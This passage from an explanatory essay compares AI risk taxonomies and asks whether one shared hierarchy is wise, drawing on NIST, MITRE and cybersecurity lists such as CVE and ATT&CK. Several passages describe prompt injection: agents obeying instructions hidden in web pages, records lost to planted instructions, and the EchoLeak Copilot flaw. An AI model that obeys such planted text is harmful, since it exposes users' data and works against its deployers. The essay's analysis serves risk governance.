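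| Dhiman's scheme | Which piece of evidence serves all three documents? | Dhiman, in openly available files |
| AIRO and VAIR | Is this system probably high-risk, and because of which facts? | The researchers; a web-standards group maintains an integrated version |
| IBM's AI Risk Atlas and Nexus | What do other lists call this risk? | IBM and outside contributors |
| MIT's AI Risk Navigator | What incidents, laws and expert ratings exist for this kind of risk? | The MIT AI Risk Initiative |

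OWASP has automated part of the job with software that checks every week for changes to its own lists, new research, newly reported software flaws and framework updates, then opens a task for the volunteers. This should catch a new edition quickly, but a person still has to decide whether each old link is correct. For example, the earlier guide directed readers to a compliance checklist for August 2026. After the July amendments postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, the links to articles still worked, but the checklist's date for those duties was wrong.

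AIRO and VAIR have the strongest institutional support. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, reviewed their concepts and added them to its Data Privacy Vocabulary, which it updates regularly. Few people use that version so far. Of the 63 works that cited AIRO, Golpayegani and colleagues found that 22 reused it, but only two did so through the group's vocabulary, including the Eticas taxonomy. Most users therefore depend on the original, which the researchers developed with grants and may find harder to maintain once the funding ends.

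VAIR also contains some purposes that lawmakers removed from drafts of the high-risk list. The researchers kept them to make the vocabulary more complete, so a bank that finds its system's purpose there can't assume the Act covers it. If each link to the law carried a date, an edition and a reviewer's name, as SNOMED International's rules suggest, the compliance officer could see which links predated the latest amendments and recheck only those.

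## Should there be one hierarchy at all?

If everyone used the same list of AI risks, volunteers wouldn't have to recheck dozens of links whenever somebody published a new edition. No existing hierarchy is good enough to be that list, but somebody could build a better one. Whether governments, companies and researchers should then adopt it depends partly on what they want it for.

### What a single list would make easier

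A single hierarchy would probably help most with counting incidents. If countries shared one set of categories and banks had to report incidents, a financial regulator could count how many banks had lost records to planted instructions and compare her total with Singapore's.

Governments could also compare priorities more easily. The Australian experts and the international Delphi panel meant such different things by "catastrophic" that the results don't show which group was more worried. A shared definition would fix that, even if two governments then ranked the risks differently.

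A single hierarchy would also save companies some work. The bank could describe its agent in one register instead of three, and its supplier could describe the product once for customers everywhere. But the saving would be limited because, as Dhiman argues, the laws would still differ in status and scope, even if they used the same names for the risks.

A NIST draft from October 2026 is a more modest version of the same idea. It guides executives who must divide money among cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains, AI and other technology risks. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes the method as "aggregating and normalizing risk information across domains", so that executives see every risk in financial, mission and reputational terms.

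That approach standardises the unit of measurement but not the categories. The bank's privacy and security teams could keep their own lists as long as each could estimate what a theft of records would cost. This might give executives most of what they want from a single hierarchy. Engineers would get much less, because two attacks with the same expected cost can need completely different fixes. Some harms are also hard to price at all, such as a customer's neighbours learning about her debts.

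### Categories that go out of date

If governments had agreed on one hierarchy in 2021, it would probably have had no category for an AI agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page. They would have had to negotiate again to add one, and in the meantime such incidents would have gone under an older category or under "other". Laws that relied on the old categories would have made everyone more reluctant to change them.

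Supporters of a single list can reply that medicine has long dealt with this problem. More than a hundred countries report causes of death using the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, a hierarchy now in its eleventh revision. When US statisticians moved from the ninth revision to the tenth, they classified one earlier year's deaths under both, which showed how much of any later change came from the new categories. AI incidents should be easier to reclassify than deaths, because a language model can reread thousands of old reports in a day.

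This is a good reply, but it works better for diseases than for attacks. The tenth and eleventh revisions of the International Classification of Diseases took effect almost thirty years apart, with smaller updates in between, and the causes of death mostly stayed the same over that time. MITRE updates ATLAS every month. A shared list could perhaps keep up if only its broad headings were fixed and specialists could change everything beneath them, but the broad headings are the least useful part for engineers.

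### The Berkeley team that gave up on a universal list

A merged list can also hide disagreements that people need to know about. One research team at the University of California, Berkeley, reached this view after setting out to create such a list.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become "intolerable" unless the developer did enough to reduce it. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) gave advice on setting these thresholds in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They needed a list of risks to set thresholds for, but the existing lists differed. They began by trying to compile all the existing taxonomies and to pick categories from others' databases, including the AI Risk Repository and AIR 2024.

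They abandoned the attempt and came to see the variety as "not necessarily a shortcoming but an opportunity" to reconsider whether a central framework suited the problem. They draw on a theory by the sociologists von Scheve and Lange, which distinguishes the source of a risk, the thing at risk and the people involved. Different people can worry about different things when they consider the same source.

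Hallucination is their example. A developer may see invented answers as a threat to its brand. A company that builds on the model may worry more that it can't see the training data, and so can't reliably adapt the model to give sound results. For users, the danger may be relying too much on the answers, and for news organisations it may be lasting damage to public trust. A list with one entry for hallucination, under "reliability", would reflect some of these concerns and silently omit others.

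But the example can also be an argument for a common vocabulary. All four groups are worried about the same behaviour, and they would find it easier to argue about its importance if they called it by the same name. They need one label with several assessments attached, which a hierarchy could provide if it recorded who made each assessment.

Disagreement about what belongs on the list is harder to accommodate. The Berkeley team's first draft, from November 2024, covered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. Three months later, after a workshop and written comments, the team published a version that also covered harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. AI companies disagreed as well. The safety frameworks that Raman and colleagues reviewed all covered weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy. OpenAI also included persuasion, while Anthropic left it out because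 it said researchers didn't yet understand it well enough. A merged list would have had to either include or omit persuasion, and both choices would have hidden the companies' disagreement from readers.

Raman and colleagues didn't manage without a list. They settled on eight categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- model autonomy
- persuasion and manipulation
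- deception
- toxicity
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption

They chose these partly because most companies and governments already prioritized them. They also found that official American, European and British documents described similar outcomes in different words. So there seems to be more agreement about the broadest headings than one would expect from the number of taxonomies.

They still acknowledge the "immense benefits" of a standard taxonomy, which would make risk assessments more uniform and easier to compare. But they want it to reflect national, cultural and organisational attitudes to risk as well as the research literature. This is easy if attitudes affect only how much risk people will accept, since two countries could share an entry for surveillance and set different limits on it. It is much harder if attitudes affect which entries exist, as with "ideological security"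 on China's list.

This is one team's experience, and the paper doesn't test whether a common list leads to worse decisions. But the team had hoped to succeed, so its complaint deserves more weight than the same complaint from someone promoting a rival taxonomy.

### Who controls the list

In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) instructed NIST to drop misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework. The instruction is a useful test of how much power politicians have over official categories, and so of what might happen to a single list maintained by one government.

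The instruction fits the framework's text rather badly. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. That subject appears in the companion Profile for generative AI, which the instruction doesn't name. The framework does include guidance to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risk. On climate, the closest passages in the executive summary are about sustainability and risks to the environment and the planet.

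NIST could therefore comply by changing a few lines, or it could read the instruction broadly and cut the Profile's entries on environmental impacts and information integrity, and perhaps its material on bias. More than sixteen months later, it has published neither version. The delay could come from caution, quiet resistance or ordinary slow drafting, but the agency hasn't explained it.

A second order had much quicker results. On 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. In *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the only consultation the order cites is a vote among Trump's social media followers. By the next day NIST had put the new term on its programme page, though one heading there still read "Using AI to Enhance Productivity" above a sentence about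 using SI.

The president's new name for the technology reached the attack catalogue within weeks. On 9 November, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition, which refers throughout its summary to "SI systems". The structure looks much the same as before, and there is no sign yet that the president has changed any category of attack. The main addition is technical. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them.

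Even a change of name causes problems. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that researchers and AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. An American official may now use almost the same word for a bank's chatbot. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI under the new name for now, and Stanciuc reports that it exempts old rules, contracts and grants. Giella reports that some agencies still say "AI", so anyone who searches American documents will need both terms for years.

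Separate lists limit the damage when one of them changes. European law still refers to AI, the AI Risk Repository still has a domain for misinformation, and anyone who dislikes NIST's next edition can use another list. If NIST maintained the only hierarchy, each change would affect every user.

The best answer to this is to give the list to a body that no single government controls, such as the International Organization for Standardization. An international list might be less political than the current ones, because each entry would need support from more than one country. That requirement might keep out "ideological security", but it might also keep out misinformation. An international committee would protect the list from sudden orders from one government, but it would also give each influential member a chance to exclude subjects it would rather not discuss.

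### How cybersecurity links its lists

Conventional cybersecurity has several lists for different purposes, with links between them, and never adopted a single hierarchy. An attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer program, shows how the lists work together. In May 2023 a criminal group exploited a flaw in the program and stole data from more than 2,000 organisations.

| List | What an entry identifies | Entry for the MOVEit theft |
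|---|---|---|
| CVE | One flaw in a particular product | CVE-2023-34362 |
| CWE | A general type of weakness | SQL injection, in which a database treats an attacker's text as a command |
| ATT&CK | Something attackers do | Exploiting an application that anyone can reach from the internet |
| NIST SP 800-53 | A control that an organisation should have | Finding and fixing flaws promptly |

Each list can change at its own speed. CVE gains tens of thousands of entries a year, while CWE's weakness types change slowly and the government's controls change even more slowly. Unlike Cisco's AI objectives, which were renumbered, each CVE number permanently refers to the same flaw, so old records keep their meaning.

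MITRE runs CVE, CWE and ATT&CK, and the US Department of Homeland Security pays for the first two. NIST uses public money to connect those two in its National Vulnerability Database, where it adds a severity score, a weakness type and the affected products to CVE entries. In 2020 a MITRE research centre that companies fund published more than 6,000 links between ATT&CK techniques and the government's controls. Government and businesses therefore both paid for the connections, and nobody had to merge the lists first.

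The links have failed in several ways. In February 2024 NIST sharply reduced its work on the database as the number of new flaws grew, and thousands of entries waited months for a score or a weakness type. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run CVE was about to expire, and the government extended it at the last moment. Most CVE entries have no published link to an ATT&CK technique. In the MOVEit case, the criminals began stealing files before the flaw had a CVE number, so the lists helped organisations respond to the attack but couldn't have helped them anticipate it.

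NIST is still trying to make the database easier to maintain. In August 2026 it asked the public how to modernise the database for vulnerability research that uses AI (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). It has also held a webinar on using AI agents to add the missing details.

A supporter of a single hierarchy could fairly object that cybersecurity's lists are less separate than they look. One organisation maintains three of them, largely for one government, and its staff can agree on how to divide the material among them. The AI lists belong to universities, volunteers, several governments and competing companies. This strong objection suggests that common management may matter more than a common hierarchy. But dependence on one organisation also made the 2025 contract scare so serious.

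### The proposal to copy this for frontier AI

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar arrangement for the most capable AI models. The team, which works with the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), borrowed the principle of "defense-in-depth" from nuclear safety and cybersecurity, where engineers use several layers of protection because any one might fail, and applied it to the frameworks themselves.

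| Approach | How it divides the work | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Functional, like NIST's framework | By task, such as governing or measuring | Whether the tasks cover every threat |
| Lifecycle | By stage, from design to monitoring after release | Company-wide work such as governance; what outsiders do |
| Threat-based, like ATLAS | By the attacker's methods | Anything without an attacker |

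They applied the functional and lifecycle approaches to the voluntary promises that leading AI companies made in July 2023. The promises didn't include reviews that could affect a release if a risk assessment went badly, or monitoring and incident response after release. A catalogue of attacks would probably not have revealed these omissions, since a missing review isn't an attack. This is a small demonstration, but it is one of the few in which someone applied different schemes to the same material to compare the results.

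Ee and colleagues also wanted NIST or an industry body to write a catalogue of detailed controls for AI. NIST SP 800-53 contains about 1,000 security controls in 20 families, but in 2023 nothing comparable existed for AI. Without such a catalogue, an engineer who finds an attack in ATLAS has no official list of controls to link it to. NIST has since begun adapting SP 800-53 to AI systems, though mainly for security.

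They also suggested splitting the catalogue of attacks, with ATLAS covering attacks on AI models and a new catalogue covering ways of using AI to attack other people and systems. They advised the owners of these databases to consider restricting public access, because a good description of how criminals use AI could help other criminals. A single public hierarchy might therefore have to leave out the most dangerous branches.

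IAPS in effect recommended a few shared lists, each for a different purpose, rather than leaving everyone to write their own. It wanted developers to agree on priorities within each approach, and to link the stages of the lifecycle to NIST's framework where possible.

### Where the comparison with cybersecurity breaks down

Many AI harms have no attacker. The bank's chatbot invented a fee waiver without being attacked, and credit software can treat applicants unfairly while working as its developers intended. ATT&CK has nothing to record in such cases. NIST ran into this difficulty at its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers cyberattacks together with harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and leaves for future work how responsibility is divided among developers, deployers and users. In the MOVEit case that division was fairly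 clear, because the software company wrote the fix and its customers installed it.

Many AI problems also have no patch. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping a customer's text separate from the database's commands. A language model processes its instructions and the customer's text together, so engineers have no equally reliable way to stop it from following instructions in the customer's text. The bank can reduce the damage by limiting what its agent can access, but it can't fix prompt injection with an update. For unfair credit software, a change that helps one group of applicants may produce more errors for another, and somebody has to decide whether that is an improvement.

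AI risks also often lack an agreed measure of severity. The MOVEit flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, so busy security teams knew to deal with it at once. The scale doesn't measure how likely an attack is, but at least everyone uses the same one. Nobody has a comparable score for dependence on a chatbot or loss of trust in the news, and people who study fairness disagree about how to define it, let alone score it.

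Despite these differences, the existing system can handle an AI flaw quite well when the flaw belongs to a particular product and its maker can repair it. For example, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, received its own number, CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. The bank could reasonably expect a number, a score and a fix for a faulty component in its agent, but none of these for its own decision to give one agent so much access.
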